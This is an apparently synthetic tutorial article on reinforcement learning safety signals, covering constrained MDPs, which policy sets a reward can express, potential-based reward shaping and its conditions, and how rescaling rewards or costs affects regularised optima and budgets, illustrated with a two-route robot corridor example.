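# Safety signals in reinforcement learning: which transformations leave the acceptable policies unchanged

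## Safety signals, policies and what counts as acceptable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The number usually measures progress at a task. Engineers who also care about damage or injury add a safety signal, which is a reward, cost, constraint or learned score that marks which behaviour is acceptable. A delivery robot might receive a reward for each parcel it delivers and a cost for each collision.

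Engineers usually change a safety signal after first defining it. They rescale it, add terms that speed up learning, spread a single final score over many steps, or replace a constraint with a penalty. They often cite a theorem to show that the change loses nothing. The theorem can be correct but irrelevant, because it shows only that the change preserves one particular set of behaviours, and the designer may have cared about a different one.

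### The model and a small example

The usual model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each such move, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its expected return is

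$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward on step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A cost $C$ works like a reward that the designer wants kept low. Its expected discounted total is $J_C(\pi)$, and the budget $d$ is the highest total the designer will allow. An MDP with a cost and a budget is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write its feasible set and its goal in the standard way, which for a single cost comes to

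$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_C(\pi) \le d\}, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J(\pi).$$

Here is the example that the later sections reuse. A robot has to reach a goal and can choose between two routes. The short route runs through a wet corridor: it incurs a cost of 1 on the first step and earns a reward of 10 on the second. The long route stays dry: it incurs no cost and earns the same reward of 10 on the third step. The discount factor is 0.9, so the short route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the long one $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The robot makes only one real decision, so a single number describes any policy: the probability $p$ of taking the short route. Then

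$$J(p) = 9p + 8.1(1-p) = 8.1 + 0.9p, \qquad J_C(p) = p.$$

With a budget of 0.5, the feasible policies are those with $p \le 0.5$. Return rises with $p$, so the best feasible policy is $p = 0.5$, which has a return of 8.55.

The budget limits the average cost per trip, so at $p = 0.5$ the robot still goes through the wet corridor on half its trips and incurs a cost of 1 each time. A designer who wants to keep the cost of every trip at or below 0.5 needs a different constraint.

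The best feasible policy is also randomised. This is normal for CMDPs but never necessary in an ordinary MDP, where at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a similar two-state problem in which every deterministic policy does worse than a randomised one. He adds that it can be hard to get people to accept randomisation in practice, since it raises questions of accountability and explanation. If randomisation is banned in the corridor, only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ remain, and only $p = 0$ is within budget.

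### Four meanings of "acceptable"

People use the word "acceptable" for at least four different sets of policies, and even this tiny example keeps them apart.

| Meaning | Test | Policies in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | highest return, cost ignored | $p = 1$ |
| Feasible | cost within budget, return ignored | $0 \le p \le 0.5$ |
| Best among the feasible | highest return within budget | $p = 0.5$ |
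| Good enough | return of at least 8.5 | $p \ge 4/9$, about 0.44 |

The minimum of 8.5 is arbitrary, but any designer who would accept less than the best has some such minimum, whether or not they state it. The optimal policy is not in the feasible set.

A proof that a change preserves one of these sets does not show that it preserves the others, as two changes to the corridor illustrate. If we double the cost and keep the budget at 0.5, the optimal policy stays at $p = 1$ because it doesn't depend on cost, but the feasible set shrinks to $p \le 0.25$ and the best feasible policy now has a value of 8.325. If we instead cut the reward on the short route from 10 to 8, the feasible set stays the same, but the optimal policy and the best feasible policy both move to $p = 0$.

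Doubling every reward keeps the optimum, the feasible set and the best feasible policy. But if the reward floor stays at 8.5, every policy now meets it, since even the dry route earns 16.2. Adding a second constraint, that the robot take the long route at most 60% of the time, leaves the best feasible policy at $p = 0.5$ but makes $p = 0$, the policy with the lowest cost, infeasible.

A transformation can preserve both the optimal set and the feasible set and still change the best feasible policy, because it can change the ranking of policies below the top. Suppose the robot has a third route, a gravel path with no cost, worth 8.0. The best feasible policy splits its trips between the wet corridor and the long dry route. Raising the gravel path's worth to 8.5 leaves the wet corridor optimal and the feasible set unchanged, but the best feasible policy now splits its trips between the wet corridor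 and the gravel path.

The policy ordering, which ranks all policies by expected return, also matters in practice. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to correctly rank the mediocre policies that training does produce. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the same standard for the same reason.

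### Sets that no single reward can express

So far, a reward, a cost and a budget have determined the designer's set of acceptable policies. A designer may also start with a list of acceptable policies and look for a signal that picks them out, but sometimes no such signal exists.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a set of acceptable policies as any non-empty set of deterministic policies in a finite environment. A reward can express such a set in a strict or a looser sense. In the strict sense, every acceptable policy is optimal and no other policy is. In the looser sense, which corresponds to "good enough", acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. The paper's main theorem is that some environments have sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express.

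The proof uses two-state environments in which the agent has two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The policy $\pi_{ij}$ takes $a_i$ in the first state and $a_j$ in the second.

In one environment the agent never reaches the second state, and the designer accepts only $\pi_{21}$. But $\pi_{22}$ differs from $\pi_{21}$ only in that state, so the two policies earn the same return under every reward.

The other environment is more interesting. The agent visits both states, and the designer accepts $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$: use each action in exactly one state, no matter which. Suppose the agent simply alternates between the states whatever it does. Each policy's return is then a sum of one term for its action in the first state and one for its action in the second, and so

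$$J(\pi_{12}) + J(\pi_{21}) = J(\pi_{11}) + J(\pi_{22}).$$

If both acceptable policies had higher value than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would exceed the right, so no reward works, even under the looser version. The two versions differ when the designer accepts every policy except $\pi_{22}$. The stricter version requires the three acceptable policies to have equal value, and by the same equation $\pi_{22}$ must then have that value too. A slightly lower reward for $a_2$ in both states satisfies the looser version, because it ranks $\pi_{22}$ last.

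Natural rules can have the same structure. One example, which Abel and colleagues give for a robot on a grid, is "always move in the same direction, whichever it is". Their proof also contains a check that one can do by hand. If some reward separates the acceptable policies from the rest, then any acceptable policy can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the acceptable set. Getting from $\pi_{12}$ to $\pi_{21}$ takes two changes, and the policy in between is unacceptable.

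For small known environments, Abel and colleagues give a linear program that either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from them by one action. They ran it on 200 random sets of policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike.

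### Whether the counterexamples count

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, accept the mathematics and object to the preferences. The reward hypothesis is the idea, due to Richard Sutton, that maximising an expected sum of rewards captures everything we mean by goals. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward (with a discount that may vary from step to step) can represent a preference exactly when the preference obeys five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, amounts to requiring that the value of a first step $t$ followed by a history $h$ always split into

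$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The step contributes its own reward and a discount on what follows. It cannot reverse which continuation is better.

On this account, the environment with the unreachable state is not a real counterexample. Bowling and colleagues assume that people prefer one policy to another because of what the policies bring about, and $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ bring about exactly the same thing. That seems right, at least while the state stays unreachable. The "each action once" case breaks the fifth axiom, because the designer wants $a_2$ in the second state after $a_1$ in the first, and $a_1$ after $a_2$. The objection has less force here, because the designer's wish is intelligible and the axiom only names what a Markov reward leaves out. Bowling and colleagues credit later work by Abel and others with a remedy, which is to enlarge the state so that it records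 what the agent did earlier. But that changes the environment, and therefore the policies under discussion.

CMDPs also violate other axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show with their own example and as the corridor shows too. The designer prefers $p = 0.5$, which is feasible, to $p = 1$, which is not. Independence requires this preference to hold when we mix each option equally with a third. Mixing them with the dry route, $p = 0$, gives $p = 0.25$ and $p = 0.5$. Both are feasible and the second earns more, so the preference reverses. Continuity fails as well. The dry route ranks between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, so some mixture of those two should be exactly as good as the dry route, but any mixture that includes $p = 1$ goes over budget.

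This can be read as an argument against budgets. If each trip through the wet corridor does a fixed amount of harm, the designer could replace the budget with a fixed penalty per wet trip, and the axioms would hold again. It can equally be read as an argument against applying independence to budgets, since an average budget is meant to let dry trips offset wet ones. On either reading, no Markov reward can make $p = 0.5$ the only optimal policy, because return in the corridor is linear in $p$ and the optimal set is therefore $p = 0$, $p = 1$ or every policy. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no single Markov reward reproduces the policy ordering given by "maximise this, subject to a threshold on that", except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, reach a similar conclusion about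 fixed reward functions for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs.

Several rewards, each with a lower bound, can do more. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if it meets every bound, without requiring it to maximise anything. The "each action once" problem then needs only two rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of steps adds up to 10, and Miura requires $a_2$ to account for at least 2 and at most 8 of them. Always taking $a_2$ gives 10 and never taking it gives 0, so both unacceptable policies fail. In general, suitable rewards and bounds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as an unacceptable one does.

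The result may require as many bounds as there are unacceptable policies, a number that can grow exponentially with the number of states, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding them. If policies can be randomised, the result also requires that no unacceptable policy behave, on average, like a mixture of acceptable ones. This condition fails if a designer accepts either route in the corridor but objects to choosing between them by coin toss, and no number of bounds can express that preference.

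There are more expressive ways of stating an objective, but Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them and argue that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

### Writing the set down

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. Two rewards can differ in form but have the same meaning, as an active and a passive sentence can, and a transformation is harmless if it changes only the form. They cite potential shaping as an example. But they first describe the meaning as an ordering over policies and then, when discussing shaping, as the optimal behaviour. Preserving the ordering is different from preserving the optimal behaviour, and each needs its own proof.

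So the first step in changing a safety signal, or in judging such a change, is to write down the set of policies that must remain acceptable. The description should specify the environment, because Abel and colleagues show that a set of policies can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. It should also specify the starting distribution. In Szepesvári's two-state problem, the best feasible policy stays in the left-hand state with probability 2/3 if the agent starts there with probability 3/4, and with probability 1 if the agent always starts there.

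For the robot, the entry might be every policy that takes the wet corridor with probability $p \le 0.5$ and earns a return of at least 8.5, from the usual start, with discount 0.9 and a cost of 1 per wet trip. These policies have $p$ between $4/9$ and $0.5$. If the designer also rules out randomized policies, the set is empty, because the dry route earns only 8.1 and the wet one exceeds the cost budget. The designer would then have to lower the minimum return to 8.1 or raise the budget to 1 before a transformation had any acceptable policies to preserve.

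## Reward changes that keep the best policies the same

Changes that alter the reward but leave the costs and budgets alone are the easiest to judge, because they cannot affect the feasible set. The best known is reward shaping, in which an engineer adds extra reward during training so that the learner finds good behaviour sooner. The robot in the corridor gets no reward until it reaches the goal. In a larger building it might wander for hours before getting there by chance, so its designer may want to reward it for making progress.

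Rewarding a learner for progress towards a goal can keep it from reaching the goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a learner that had to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states with no discounting. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer then adds 3 for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now give a total of $3 - 2 = 1$, so a learner that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

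The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 from the reward for every step away from the goal. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of $-2$, as they did under the original reward.

### The potential-shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this cure general. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

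$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. The policies that are optimal with the added term are then exactly the policies that were optimal without it. Porteus had established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method", according to the lecture note *Reward Shaping*, but reinforcement learning researchers usually cite the 1999 paper.

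The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Take any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted shaping terms along it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state between the first and the last contributes twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and both times with the same discount. Mathematicians call this telescoping. If the path goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Averaging over starting states gives, for every policy,

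$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The policy has no influence on where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount.

The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states, because shaping leaves the gap in return between any two policies unchanged. It therefore preserves the whole ordering of policies as well as the optimal set, and a policy within 0.1 of the best stays within 0.1. The proof also doesn't use the transition probabilities, so a designer can add a potential without knowing how the environment behaves and still preserve this ordering.

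Here is how it helps in the corridor. Call the state inside the wet corridor $w$ and the two states along the dry route $d_1$ and $d_2$. Set each potential to the best return still available from that state: 9 at the start, 10 at $w$, 9 at $d_1$, 10 at $d_2$ and 0 at the goal. The step into the wet corridor now earns $0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$, and the step from there to the goal earns $10 - 10 = 0$. The step onto the dry route earns $0.9 \times 9 - 9 = -0.9$, and the rest of that route earns 0. The short route still beats the long one by 0.9, but the robot now sees the difference on its very first step. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the optimal value makes learning easy in just this way, and that a designer should therefore try to approximate that value. (The same effect is available without touching the reward: Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are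 Equivalent*, proved that a learner whose value estimates start at the potential makes the same updates.)

Shaping can, however, change which policies meet a fixed minimum return. In the example, the routes are now worth 0 and $-0.9$, so a designer who accepts any policy with a return of at least 8.5 would accept none. The designer has to lower the minimum by the starting potential, from 8.5 to $-0.5$, to accept the same policies as before.

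*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that a common explanation of the theorem, that a loop earns no shaping reward, is too strong. A loop of $n$ steps that returns to $s$ earns $(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is positive when the potential is negative. For example, a two-step loop with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Phi(s) = -20$ earns 3.8. But every endless path from $s$ collects a total discounted shaping reward of 20 whatever the agent does, so the loop only makes part of that reward arrive earlier.

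The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learner. Suppose a programmer leaves it out and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with a potential of 10 in both dry states and 0 everywhere else. The short route is still worth 9. The long route gains 10 on its first step and loses 10 on its third, but discounting multiplies the loss by 0.81, so the route is now worth $8.1 + 10 - 8.1 = 10$ and becomes the better choice.

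### Why no other added term is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term is not of the potential form, it changes the optimal policies for some transition law and some task reward. People tend to overstate this result, which does not imply that the term changes the optimal policies in the designer's own environment. The abstract of the 1999 paper includes the qualification that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

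Suppose the designer gives the robot an extra reward of 1 on the last step of the long route. That raises the long route's return from 8.1 to 8.91, which is still less than the short route's 9. The bonus changes the return of only one route, so it cannot be potential shaping, but it is safe here because the short route stays optimal.

Suppose the robot slips in the wet corridor with probability $q$ and loses a step when it does. The short route is worth $9 - 0.9q$. Without the bonus, it beats the long route for every $q$ below 1. With the bonus, the long route wins when $q$ exceeds 0.1. The bonus is therefore safe only if the designer knows that slips are rare.

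Setting the task reward to zero shows why the converse holds. Every policy is then optimal, so an added term keeps the optimal set unchanged only if it gives every policy the same return. It must do this under every transition law that the designer cannot rule out, and almost no terms except potential-based ones meet that condition.

Which reward changes are safe depends on what the designer can rule out about the environment. The original proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, which is almost never true. A robot on a grid, for example, cannot jump across the building. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) consider a designer who knows which moves are impossible but nothing else about the transition probabilities. They show that the converse still holds under a mild condition called distinguishing actions. The condition is that whenever a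 state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to each, so the agent might be able to choose between them. A grid with unknown walls and noise satisfies this, so ruling out jumps across the building gives the designer no new safe terms to add. The bonus in the slipping example was safe because of a fact about probabilities, which this designer does not know.

Jenner and colleagues treat the shaping term as the gradient of the potential, by analogy with physics, where the work done against a conservative force depends only on the end points of a path. The analogy gives a way to check whether an added term comes from a potential. The check compares the total discounted extra reward along two different two-step paths that share a start state and an end state. If the totals differ, the term does not come from a potential. If they agree for every such pair, it does, provided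 that any two moves out of a state can continue to a common state one step later. The corridor does not meet this condition. The wet route has reached the goal after two steps and the dry one has not, so there is no pair of paths to compare, and the check would miss the bonus on the long route.

### Where an episode ends

The telescoping proof needs the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, to disappear. It does so if the path never ends. In practice most training runs in episodes, which stop when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the sum for an episode that stops after $N$ steps. If the original return is $U$, the shaped return is

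$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The middle term depends on where the episode stops and when, and the agent's actions influence both.

In the corridor, suppose the goal has a potential of $-20$. The short route reaches it after two steps and the long route after three. Leaving out the starting potential, which both routes share, they are worth

$$9 + 0.81 \times (-20) = -7.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 8.1 + 0.729 \times (-20) = -6.48.$$

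The long route has the higher return, so the robot learns to delay reaching a state with a low potential. This happens for any goal potential below about $-11.1$.

In the infinite version of the problem, the robot stays at the goal forever and earns a shaping reward of $0.9 \times (-20) + 20 = 2$ at each step. After the short route, these rewards have a total discounted value of 16.2, which exactly offsets the 16.2 the robot lost on arrival. If the programmer stops the episode at the goal, the robot doesn't earn these later rewards, so the loss is not offset.

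The same arithmetic explains a more common mistake, which is adding a constant $c$ to every reward when episodes can end. In a task that never ends, adding the constant is harmless because it amounts to potential shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 2$, that potential is $-20$. But if episodes stop at the goal, the short route collects the extra 2 twice and the long route collects it three times. Their discounted returns are then 12.8 and 13.52, so the long route wins by 0.72, the same margin as before. An engineer who shifts all rewards upwards so that none is negative may therefore be rewarding the agent for taking longer to reach the goal.

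Grześ gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first gives the agent $100 + 10\gamma$ and entering the second gives it $1000\gamma$, so it prefers the goal with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$, or about 0.1. When there are several goals, this problem arises even without discounting. If there is only one goal and no discounting, the leftover term is the same for every policy that reaches the goal, so the goal's potential doesn't affect which of those policies is best.

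One fix is to add the shaping term on every step, including the last, and set the potential to zero in the state where the episode stops. *Reward Shaping* has an equivalent rule for finite problems, which keeps the final potential and subtracts it from the final reward. Grześ had once proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step instead, but explains that this fails because the sum then stops one state earlier and leaves that state's potential behind. In the corridor, the leftover terms would be $0.9\,\Phi(w)$ for the short route and $0.81\,\Phi(d_2)$ for the long one.

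The potential must also be zero when an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent has reached. That state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

Suppose training cuts off every episode after two steps and the learner ignores any reward after that. The long route has only reached $d_2$ by then, so it earns nothing, while the short route earns 9. If the designer gives $d_2$ a potential of 12, the long route is credited with $0.81 \times 12 = 9.72$, which is more than 9, so the robot learns to be standing outside the goal when time runs out. Setting the final potential to zero prevents this.

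But a designer should first decide whether the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is there only to make training convenient, the robot will have time to finish the long route in use, and preserving the best policies of the truncated problem is the wrong goal. A final potential of 10 at $d_2$, the true value of the rest of the route, gives the long route its correct value of $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The leftover term then replaces the return that the cut-off removed, but only as accurately as the potential estimates that return, so the general guarantee no longer applies.

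Two further conditions matter less often. Without discounting, Klassen requires an end state that the agent can never leave and that gives no further reward. Every policy must be certain to reach this state, and its potential must be zero. With discounting and infinitely many states, the potential must be bounded. Take a corridor of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a discount factor of 0.9 and potential $(1/0.9)^n$ in state $n$. Walking forward forever earns a shaping reward of 0 at each step, while standing still in state 0 earns $-0.1$ at each step, or $-1$ in total after discounting. The potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it, so the discounted potential stays at 1 as the agent walks, and walking earns 1 more than standing still. In an environment with finitely many states, every potential is bounded, so this problem cannot occur.

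### Potentials that change during training

Engineers often do not have a good potential at the start. They estimate one as training goes on, from the learner's own value estimates or from a person's feedback, and then the potential of a given state changes from one day to the next. The original proof assumed a fixed potential, and some researchers thought that the potential had to settle down before the learner could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it does not. If the agent arrives in $s$ at time $t$ and in the next state $s'$ at time $t'$, the term to add is

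$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t).$$

The sum telescopes as before and leaves $-\Phi(s_0,t_0)$. Devlin and Kudenko illustrate the result with potentials drawn at random throughout training, which never converge.

The condition is that the potential used for each state must be the one in force when the agent arrived there. The amount the agent gains on arrival then cancels the amount it gives up on departure. A program can easily break this pairing by looking up both potentials at the moment of the update. Suppose all potentials are 0 when the robot enters the wet corridor, and an update raises the corridor's potential to 2 before the robot leaves. With the correct pairing, the robot gains nothing on arrival and gives up nothing on departure. If both potentials are looked up late, it gives up 2, discounted to 1.8, so the short route falls from 9 to 7.2 and the long route looks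 better. Any rise of more than 1 between arrival and departure reverses the choice.

The boundary conditions still apply, and Bahrpeyma restates the theorem with either a single bound on the potentials at all times or, for tasks that end, a final potential that does not depend on the agent's actions. Grześ's rule for time limits also relies on letting a state's potential change over time, since it gives a state one potential in the middle of an episode and another at the end.

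Devlin and Kudenko also assume that the learner chooses between actions by comparing their values, never by their absolute size. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect such a learner. A learner that tries an action only if its value exceeds a fixed level would behave differently.

### Scaling, redistribution and other changes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), catalogues potential shaping and other changes to a reward by which of the reward's consequences they leave unchanged. They were studying reward learning, in which a program infers a reward from human choices or demonstrations but cannot distinguish between rewards that would have produced the same data. The same mathematics applies when an engineer changes a reward on purpose.

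The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every return by that number too, so the ordering of policies stays the same.

A less familiar change redistributes reward over next states. When an action can lead to several next states, the designer may raise the reward for some and lower it for others, as long as the expected reward for the action stays the same. Suppose the first step into the wet corridor leads into a puddle one time in ten, without slowing the robot down. The designer subtracts 9 from the reward when the robot hits the puddle and adds 1 when it misses. The average change is $0.1 \times (-9) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, so every policy has the same expected return as before. However, each trip by the short route used to return exactly 9, and now nine in ten return 10 and the tenth returns 0. This can change which policy is best for a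 designer who cares about the worst trip. Redistribution also depends on the probabilities being right. If the robot hits the puddle two times in ten, the same change lowers the short route's average return by 1, to 8, and the long route becomes better with 8.1.

A designer can also change the reward for transitions that the agent can never reach from its usual starting states. Skalse and colleagues call this masking. If no door leads from the robot's part of the building to the server room, the designer can assign any reward inside the server room without changing the expected return from the usual start. Masking can change which action would be best inside the room, so Skalse and colleagues do not count it as preserving the optimal policies when a policy has to be optimal in every state.

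In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) settled which reward changes preserve the policy ordering, a question Skalse and colleagues had left open. In an environment where the agent can reach every state, two rewards order all policies identically if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states turns one into the other.

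A designer who needs only the optimal set has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues describe all the permissible changes with one condition. A new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as the old one if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was optimal under the old reward. $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new problem. In other words, the designer may choose any values for the states, set the rewards for the optimal actions to match them, and make every other action worse by as much or as little as desired.

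Raising the worth of the gravel path in the previous section was a change of this kind, and it altered the best policy within the budget. To verify the condition, the designer also has to know which actions were optimal before the change, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. Potential shaping does not require this knowledge.

Skalse and colleagues show that a monotonic transformation, which keeps larger rewards larger, does not in general preserve the optimal policies, even if it maps zero to zero. Engineers sometimes use one to compress large rewards, on the grounds that the order of the rewards stays the same. Suppose one action gives a reward of 6 for certain, and another gives 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The certain 6 is better than the gamble's average of 5. Squaring every reward changes the averages to 36 and 50, which makes the gamble better. Taking square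 roots has the opposite effect, and can make a cautious action look better than a gamble that was worth taking.

The same problem affects safety signals learned from comparisons. In a common method, people pick the better of two behaviours, and a program fits a reward to their choices. If people never made mistakes, even unlimited data on short stretches of behaviour would, in some environments, determine the reward only up to a monotonic transformation, and the learned reward could favour the wrong policy wherever chance plays a part. Mistakes help if they become more frequent, according to a known formula, as two behaviours get closer in value, because the size of the difference can then be inferred from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole trajectories then determine the reward up to masking and a potential that is equal in all starting states, neither of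 which alters the policy ordering. They stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on infinite data, and real human errors are unlikely to follow the formula.

### Why scaling changes a regularised optimum

So far the learner has maximised only expected return. Many modern methods also add a bonus proportional to the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, or subtract a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from a reference policy, which measures how far the policy has moved from that reference. Engineers call this regularisation. The weight on the bonus or penalty, $\alpha$, sets how much return the learner will give up to be more random or to stay closer to the reference policy.

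With an entropy term, the robot in the corridor maximises

$$8.1 + 0.9p + \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is again the probability of taking the short route. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.9/\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the robot takes the wet corridor on about 71% of its trips. If the designer doubles every reward, the 0.9 becomes 1.8 and the share rises to 86%. Multiplying the original rewards by ten raises it to 99.99%. The expected cost in this example equals $p$, so the robot would stay within a budget of 0.75 under the original rewards but exceed it under the doubled ones.

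Scaling the reward can change the best policy under regularisation because it affects only one term of the objective. Multiplying the reward by $c > 0$ changes the objective from $J + \alpha H$ to $cJ + \alpha H$, which has the same best policy as $J + (\alpha/c)H$. Scaling the reward up therefore weakens the regularisation. To keep the same best policy, a designer must also multiply $\alpha$ by $c$.

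Potential shaping does not change the trade-off between return and entropy. It lowers every policy's expected return by the same constant and does not affect its entropy, so the regularised objective falls by that constant for every policy. Skalse and colleagues prove this using the soft Q-function, which gives the value of each action when the agent will continue to be rewarded for entropy. Shaping lowers the soft value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The optimal regularised policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, so shaping multiplies these exponentials by the same factor for every action in a state, and the probabilities stay the same. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) likewise shows that shaping preserves the optimality of randomised policies, and that adding it to soft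 Q-learning, an algorithm that learns these values, does not reduce the learner's ability to find an optimal policy.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the earlier catalogue but leave regularisers other than entropy to future work. The argument about constants also applies to the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, because the only property of entropy it uses is that entropy depends on the policy and not on the reward. Potential shaping therefore preserves a KL-regularised optimum too, but scaling does not.

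Scaling the rewards can greatly change the optimal regularised policy when the reference policy is cautious. Suppose the reference policy takes the wet corridor on 10% of trips and $\alpha$ is 1. The optimal regularised policy multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9 by $e^{0.9}$, which gives $p \approx 0.21$. Doubling the rewards gives 0.40, and multiplying them by ten gives 0.999. A designer who relied on the reference policy to keep the robot out of the wet corridor would lose that protection by changing the units of reward.

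The table below shows what each change preserves. "Kept" assumes the usual starting states and, for potential shaping, the conditions on endings and bounds given earlier.

| Change to the reward | Optimal set | Policy ordering | Entropy- or KL-regularised optimum | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Kept | Kept | Kept | Where and when episodes stop |
| Positive scaling | Kept | Kept | Changes, unless $\alpha$ scales too | Whether the learner regularises |
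| Redistribution over next states | Kept | Kept | Kept | Transition probabilities |
| Masking unreachable transitions | Kept | Kept | Kept in states the agent can reach | Which states the agent can reach |
| General optimality-preserving change | Kept | Can change | Can change | Transition probabilities and the optimal actions |
| Monotonic but non-linear change | Can change | Can change | Can change | Enough to compare the policies directly |

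The policy ordering column is the relevant one for a designer with a budget. None of these transformations changes the costs, so one that keeps the ordering also keeps the best feasible policy. In the corridor, the best feasible policy stays at $p = 0.5$ under potential shaping, scaling or redistribution. Adding a potential to the cost, however, shifts every policy's total cost while the budget stays fixed, so it can change which policies are feasible.

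## Rescaling or reshaping a cost that has a budget

To keep the same policies feasible after shaping or scaling a cost, an engineer has to move the budget in the same way.

### Moving the budget

Suppose an engineer multiplies a cost $C$ by a positive number $k$ and then adds a potential:

$$C'(s,a,s') = k\,C(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms telescope as they did for rewards, so every policy's expected cost becomes

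$$J_{C'}(\pi) = k\,J_C(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

A policy therefore meets the original budget $d$ exactly when it meets the new budget

$$d' = kd - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

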